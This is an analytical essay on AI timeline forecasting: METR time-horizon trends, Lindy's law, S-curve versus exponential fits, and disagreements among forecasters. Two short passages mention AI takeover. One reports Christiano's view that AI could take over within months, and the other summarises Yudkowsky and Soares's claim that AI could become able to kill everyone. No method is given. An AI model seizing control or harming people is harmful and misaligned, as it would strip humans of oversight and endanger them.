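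The forecasters' simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One assumes progress merely continues at its recent, faster pace. Another extrapolates the speed-up that staff report, and a third extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research that AI has taken over. The dates roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but several of these methods use evidence from the same company, so they could share a mistake.

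In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are "updating too quickly". Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but then grew less comfortable with that position. Tadepalli objects that extra computation for experiments may have driven much of Anthropic's acceleration and, more importantly, that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often accept that AI will automate AI research but think a lack of data from other fields will then hold it up, so METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds.

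Others did change their minds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, though many sceptics remain. If these people were responding to the same assessment, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be.

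The longer record suggests slow correction more than overreaction. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should be about equally likely to revise a date in either direction, whatever the last revision was. Kokotajlo's revisions came in runs. His median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027 by the end of 2022. It rose at every revision in 2025 and has fallen since. We would expect runs like these if he adjusted too little to each new piece of evidence and had to make up the difference later. They could also occur if successive pieces of news happened to point the same way, and three runs are too few to be sure.

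The November revision may be an exception. Moving the date earlier was reasonable, since METR had found signs of acceleration that were very unlikely under the model. But a move that large is justified only if METR's central estimate is close to the truth, and the public evidence is also consistent with a smaller role for AI.

### How far apart are forecasters now?

Other forecasters still differ by decades. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a poll from April and May. The Free Press Journal reported on DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis's expectations in October, and Digg reported on those of his co-founder Shane Legg in November.

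| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Median superforecaster | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
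| Median expert | The same | 2050 |

Legg and Hassabis may not disagree about pace. Legg's milestone is the least that would count as AGI. Hassabis sets a very high bar, and has proposed testing whether an AI system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Someone could expect Legg's milestone by the end of 2027 and Hassabis's in 2028 or 2029 without contradicting themselves.

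The definitions make the gap between the AI Futures Project and the institute's panel harder to explain. Surpassing top experts at virtually everything is a higher bar than surpassing 90th-percentile professionals, yet the AI Futures Project expects it about twenty years sooner. The panel's dates also assume that the milestone arrives this century, and allowing for the chance that it doesn't would make them later and widen the gap.

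Part of the gap arises because the panel answered before METR's assessment appeared. But in January, Lifland's median for the higher bar was already 2035, more than a decade before the panel's dates for the lower one. The superforecasters seem to have shortened their timelines a lot since 2022, when they gave transformative AI less than a 4% chance by 2070. The comparison is loose, because transformative AI had to transform the economy as well as outperform professionals.

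Forecasters still disagree about pace, or about how much measured progress matters. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. Much of their disagreement is over whether high benchmark scores mean AI is close to replacing workers. The 2025 survey couldn't settle such a dispute. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

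Even the expected time between two milestones depends on the forecaster's theory of how AI develops. In April 2025, Lifland placed AGI one year after the superhuman coder because he expected automated research to solve the remaining problems quickly. Someone who shares Tadepalli's doubts could accept Lifland's date for the coder and still put AGI twenty years later.

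## Should a forecaster assume that the present trend will continue?

For a year or two ahead, the recent trend is usually the best starting point, because people who predicted that AI progress was about to level off have a poor record. The trend is a less reliable guide further ahead, since every exponential trend ends and forecasters can rarely tell from early data when it will. Even someone who knew exactly how fast a measure of AI progress would rise could be badly wrong about when human-level AI will arrive, because nobody knows what value of that measure would correspond to human-level AI, or whether any value would.

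### Why trends outlast their explanations

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published the essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared doubts about AI to people's reaction in the first weeks of Covid, when they looked at the small number of cases and ignored how fast it was growing. He extended METR's chart to predict that models would be able to work on their own for eight hours by the middle of 2026. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. He was right about METR's tasks, but OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

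Trends like this can last because they have many causes, and one can take over when another weakens. When larger pretraining runs disappointed developers in late 2024, training models to reason became the main source of gains. People who had foreseen the problem with pretraining were still wrong about the trend. Forecasters can usually see an obstacle in advance, but the way around it may not have been invented yet.

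Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) collects premature predictions of a slowdown. (A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and then flattens.) United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected solar power's growth to stall, but both trends continued.

Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so the cases don't show how often a trend continues. Farmer and Lafond provide better evidence because they tested every forecast that their data on 53 technologies allowed, but they left out 13 technologies that hadn't clearly become cheaper. Extending the current trend did at least as well as the forecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which is a fairer test, although many of its questions were about things that change slowly.

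### What is Lindy's law?

Alexander suggests a default for people who know nothing about what drives a trend. Under Lindy's law, named after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long shows would run, a thing will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is *a* years old, then

chance that it lasts at least *t* more years = a / (a + t)

A trend that has lasted six years has an even chance of lasting six more. It has a 75% chance of lasting two more years and a 25% chance of lasting eighteen more.

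The usual reason for assuming that a trend will continue is that we are probably not seeing it at a special moment. If we see a trend at a random point in its life, there is an even chance that more of it lies ahead than behind. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned this way when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting at least another two years and eight months but no more than another 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

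Alexander dates AI's present trend from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote, and estimates a 22% chance that it will end within two years. But the estimate depends on which trend we mean, since METR's time horizon has been growing at its faster pace only since about the start of 2024.

| Age of the trend | Lasts 1 more year | 2 more years | 5 more years | 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
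| 3 years (the faster pace) | 75% | 60% | 38% | 23% |
| 7 years (rapid growth at any pace) | 88% | 78% | 58% | 41% |

The rule also doesn't predict how a trend will end. In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Lindy's law would have given that pace an even chance of lasting until 2031. But the pace had probably already sped up about a year before the report, ending the trend.

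The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, shows that Gott's argument fails as a general rule. If you meet a woman on her 50th birthday, Gott's formula gives her a one-in-three chance of living past 150. The formula goes wrong because it ignores what we already know about how long people live. Learning something's age should only rule out the lifespans it has already exceeded, leaving the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. This produces Gott's formula only if we know of no time scale that matters, in the past or the future.

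Some parts of AI progress have a known time scale. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year for three years, to roughly $40 billion a year. Under Lindy's law, that growth has a one-in-four chance of lasting another nine years, by which time the company would be spending more than 80 times the output of today's world economy. Astral Codex Ten accepts that understanding the process is better than using the law. The law is a fallback for the parts nobody understands, such as how long researchers will keep finding new methods.

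Alexander later used Lindy's law to answer people who think human-level AI needs a new kind of system. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* notes that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old. The law therefore gives an equally important advance an even chance of arriving within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that needing a breakthrough puts human-level AI decades away. But a breakthrough also takes time to develop, and GPT-4 came out almost six years after the transformer.

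### Growth that did end

World population is the standard example of an exponential trend that stopped. Its growth peaked in the 1960s at about 2% a year and has since fallen below 1%. If it had stayed at 2% from 1965, there would now be about 11 billion people instead of 8.3 billion. Growth slowed because people had smaller families as more children survived, more women went to school and took jobs, and contraception spread.

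United Nations forecasters underestimated the fall in birth rates, which ended exponential population growth. A forecaster who assumed that present trends would continue would therefore have done well on birth rates but badly on population. AI forecasters face a similar choice about which trend to extend. Chip sales are growing more slowly than in 2023 while test scores are rising faster, and the two trends may not be able to continue together for long.

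A common reply is that a long trend consists of many S-curves, with a new technology taking over as each old one matures. The airspeed record rose this way through several generations of engine, including propeller engines and turbojets. It has then stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour for fifty years, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. A trend can therefore outlast its original cause, but the next technology may not arrive on time.

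### Two curves that look the same

Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today. In one future, the length doubles every four months without limit. In the other, growth starts at almost the same rate but levels off at 1,000 hours. If E is the value on the exponential, the value on the S-curve is

S = E / (1 + E/1,000)

| Months from now | Exponential | S-curve | S-curve is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 0.1% |
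| 12 | 8 hours | 7.9 hours | 0.8% |
| 20 | 32 hours | 31 hours | 3% |
| 24 | 64 hours | 60 hours | 6% |
| 36 | 512 hours | 339 hours | 34% |
| 48 | 4,096 hours | 804 hours | 80% |

For twenty months the exponential and the S-curve agree to within about 3%, far less than METR's error bars, which have typically been a factor of two in each direction. The gap reaches a factor of two only after 40 months, when the S-curve is halfway to its ceiling. The ceiling hardly affects the forecast for month-long tasks (167 hours), which AI reaches after about 30 months on the exponential and 31 on the S-curve. But AI reaches year-long tasks (2,000 hours) after 44 months on the exponential and never on the S-curve.

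Small changes in early data can greatly change an estimate of the ceiling. Suppose three readings, a year apart, are 1, 8 and 64 hours. These lie exactly on an exponential, so the fitted curve has no ceiling. If the last reading is 61 hours instead, the S-curve through the three points levels off at about 1,000 hours. If it is 50, the ceiling is about 176 hours. METR gives this instability and the lack of any sign that growth is slowing as reasons for not fitting such a curve.

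More precise data wouldn't fully solve the problem. The formula above assumes that the limit on growth takes effect in proportion to the level reached, as when an epidemic slows because half of an infected person's friends have already had the disease. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that a real limit may have no effect until late in the process. For example, a new product's first buyers are enthusiasts, and a forecaster may learn nothing from their behaviour about whether everyone else will want it. Forecasters sometimes know the ceiling for other reasons, since a disease can't infect more people than there are, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on the length of task AI can do.

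*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania paper dated 9 February, is Alexander's leading example of a premature ceiling. It fits an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and puts the turning point, where growth stops accelerating, at 6 June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5, released that August, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if the curve passed close to that value, the ceiling was at most about four and a half hours.

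The Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the S-curve paper appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". The evidence against the paper took longer to arrive. METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, then lowered it to about 12 hours in March after correcting a mistake in its analysis. The estimate used revised tasks, which had raised GPT-5's result to 3.6 hours and would have raised the S-curve's ceiling to about 7 hours. The corrected interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5.3 hours, below that ceiling, so the result was strong but not conclusive evidence against the S-curve. GPT-6 Astra's result of 40 hours in September was conclusive.

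Ge and colleagues' method made an early ceiling more likely. They chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in time, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm of time. With squared errors, missing GPT-5's time by 30 minutes counts 900 times as much as missing GPT-4's by one minute, although each error is roughly a quarter of the model's time. The latest few models therefore determined most of the curve's shape.

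Their preferred, more careful model multiplies an S-curve for the underlying language model by another for reasoning, with turning points in November 2024 and June 2026. It stays close to METR's old trend until about July 2026, then levels off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, but they also thought continued exponential growth was plausible.

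They also proved that when the effects of several such technologies multiply together and the technologies mature one after another, growth on a logarithmic scale falls in steps. With three technologies, it falls from three units to two, then one, then none. METR's line instead became steeper in 2024, which in this framework means that a new technology arrived and added more growth than the maturing ones were losing.

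The old exponential also did badly. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's revised 3.6 hours would have given about 13 hours by September 2026, a third of what METR found. Forecasters who extended the trend were much closer than those who predicted a slowdown, but they also missed an important change.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation predicts progress well on tasks AI can already do to some extent, but badly on tasks it can't do at all, where there is no performance to measure yet. Forecasters who rely on extrapolation tend to imagine future AI as a better and cheaper version of today's.

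Erdil's best evidence is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do at the time. It doesn't mention answering questions, understanding text, generating images, programming or mathematics. Someone who extended the trends in that table would have missed nearly everything people now use AI for.

Erdil finds the same mistake in a well-known 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect, and assumes that 23% of that work would be profitable to automate. He then multiplies the resulting 4.6% of all work by a 15% cost saving to get his estimate. Erdil considers this reasonable for a slightly better language model, but it leaves out every task that AI will learn to do during those ten years.

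In the spring of 2026, successive leading models scored below 1% on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. A forecaster who assumed that trend would continue would have expected no progress, but by November the best score on the same setup was 79%.

For tasks like these, Erdil would start from the human brain, which proves that the task is possible with a known amount of computation. He estimates that developers already have enough computation and, for most tasks, enough data, so they lack only a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, and developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. Suppose the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between those figures, and total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030. That growth would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten, which gives a 16–20% chance of success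 by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for the model being wrong, then says the true figure should be higher because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

The first half of Erdil's argument is stronger than the second. He gets the 10% by spreading probability evenly over a huge range, much as the Bio Anchors forecast did, and a different range would give a different answer. He also takes his examples from skills that AI did go on to learn, which makes extrapolation look as though it always underestimates progress. But in the mid-2010s several companies promised to sell driverless cars by about 2020, which was far too optimistic. If AI can't yet do a task, its scores provide little evidence for either an early date or a late one.

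### The right speed and the wrong date

How long AI takes to reach a given level of capability depends on how far it has to go as well as how fast it is progressing. In Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, written in late 2024, Steve Newman complained that people argue about whether AI is a speedboat or a rowboat and forget to ask how wide the water is. He thought AI was a speedboat crossing the Pacific, meaning that it was moving fast but had a long way to go.

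Newman's reason is that we test AI on tasks that are easy to test, and these are also the easiest to train it on. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win everything, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate. His list of untested jobs includes managing a class of eight-year-olds, writing a tightly plotted novel and sorting out a struggling team. A reader objected that for some of these jobs AI needs only access to information, such as a team's email history, rather than more intelligence. That is a good objection to the list, but the robot example doesn't depend on the list.

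The table shows how long AI would take to reach three possible goals, measured by METR's time horizon at 50% success, starting from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September 2026.

| Time horizon needed | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| One work-year | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Ten work-years | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |

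At the current pace, AI systems would progress from tasks that take a month of work to tasks that take ten years in only about two years, so not knowing which of these is the goal adds little uncertainty to the forecast. Newman's argument matters more if the trend doesn't measure the missing abilities. An AI system could complete longer and longer programming tasks without learning to judge which programs are worth writing, and in that case counting doublings would not give the right date.

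*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a line which has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But it argues that nobody knows which abilities a given height on the line corresponds to. For example, researchers can forecast perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but they couldn't have said in advance which perplexity would correspond to which level of chess. Similarly, nobody can say at what height on the line AI becomes able to kill everyone. The book therefore argues about what superhuman AI would do and avoids predicting when it will arrive.

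Time horizons mean more to most people than perplexity does, but the objection still applies. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they found that difficulty stays flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Nobody knows whether the same is true between a week and a year, because METR has had so few tasks of that length. If it is, the time horizon could shoot up while ability rises at its usual pace. If long tasks are instead unusually hard, the trend in time horizons could flatten without any slowdown in ability.

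### What does the mathematics add?

Given all this uncertainty, a formula may forecast no better than a curve drawn by hand. The blogger dynomight points out in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* that a mathematical forecast contains made-up numbers just as an intuitive one does, and that the mathematics only makes them harder to argue with.

In dynomight's view, a simulation is worth building when the rules are well understood but their consequences are too complicated to work out in one's head. Climate forecasts meet both conditions. A forecast of how many countries will have nuclear weapons in 2105 fails the first, and dynomight would trust a good forecaster who noticed that the number had risen by nine in 80 years and guessed about 18. The time-horizon model behind *AI 2027* fails the second, because it mostly predicts how fast one number will rise. Its main point, which can be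 made without equations, is that if 80% success on year-long tasks means AGI is close, then AGI is close unless the trend on METR's chart slows down.

Dynomight drew 50 plausible futures by hand as curves on the chart, then counted how many had reached each level by each date.

| Task length at 80% success | Median date | Curves that reach it by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Early 2032 | 94% |
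| One year | Late 2034 | 88% |
| Ten years | Late 2037 | 54% |

The median dates seem to count only the curves that reach the given task length. The earliest tenth of arrivals come by mid-2029 for one-year tasks but by early 2029 for ten-year tasks. That would be impossible if both figures covered all 50 curves, because a rising curve must pass one year before it reaches ten. Counting every curve moves the median for ten-year tasks from 2037 to after 2045.

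Dynomight's curves also look too slow so far. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at 80% success is very roughly 7 hours. If that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2028, sooner than on at least nine in ten of those curves.

More elaborate mathematics doesn't necessarily produce better forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues modelled computation and algorithms separately, which is closer to what dynomight asks for, but the relationship they assumed between computation and task length stopped holding within about a year. The rules of AI progress aren't yet understood well enough for a simulation to have much advantage over a sketch.

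A formula makes it possible to work out what a forecast's assumptions imply, as titotal did with the *AI 2027* curve. On that curve, a system with no abilities becomes a superhuman coder within four years, which hardly anyone would have drawn by hand.
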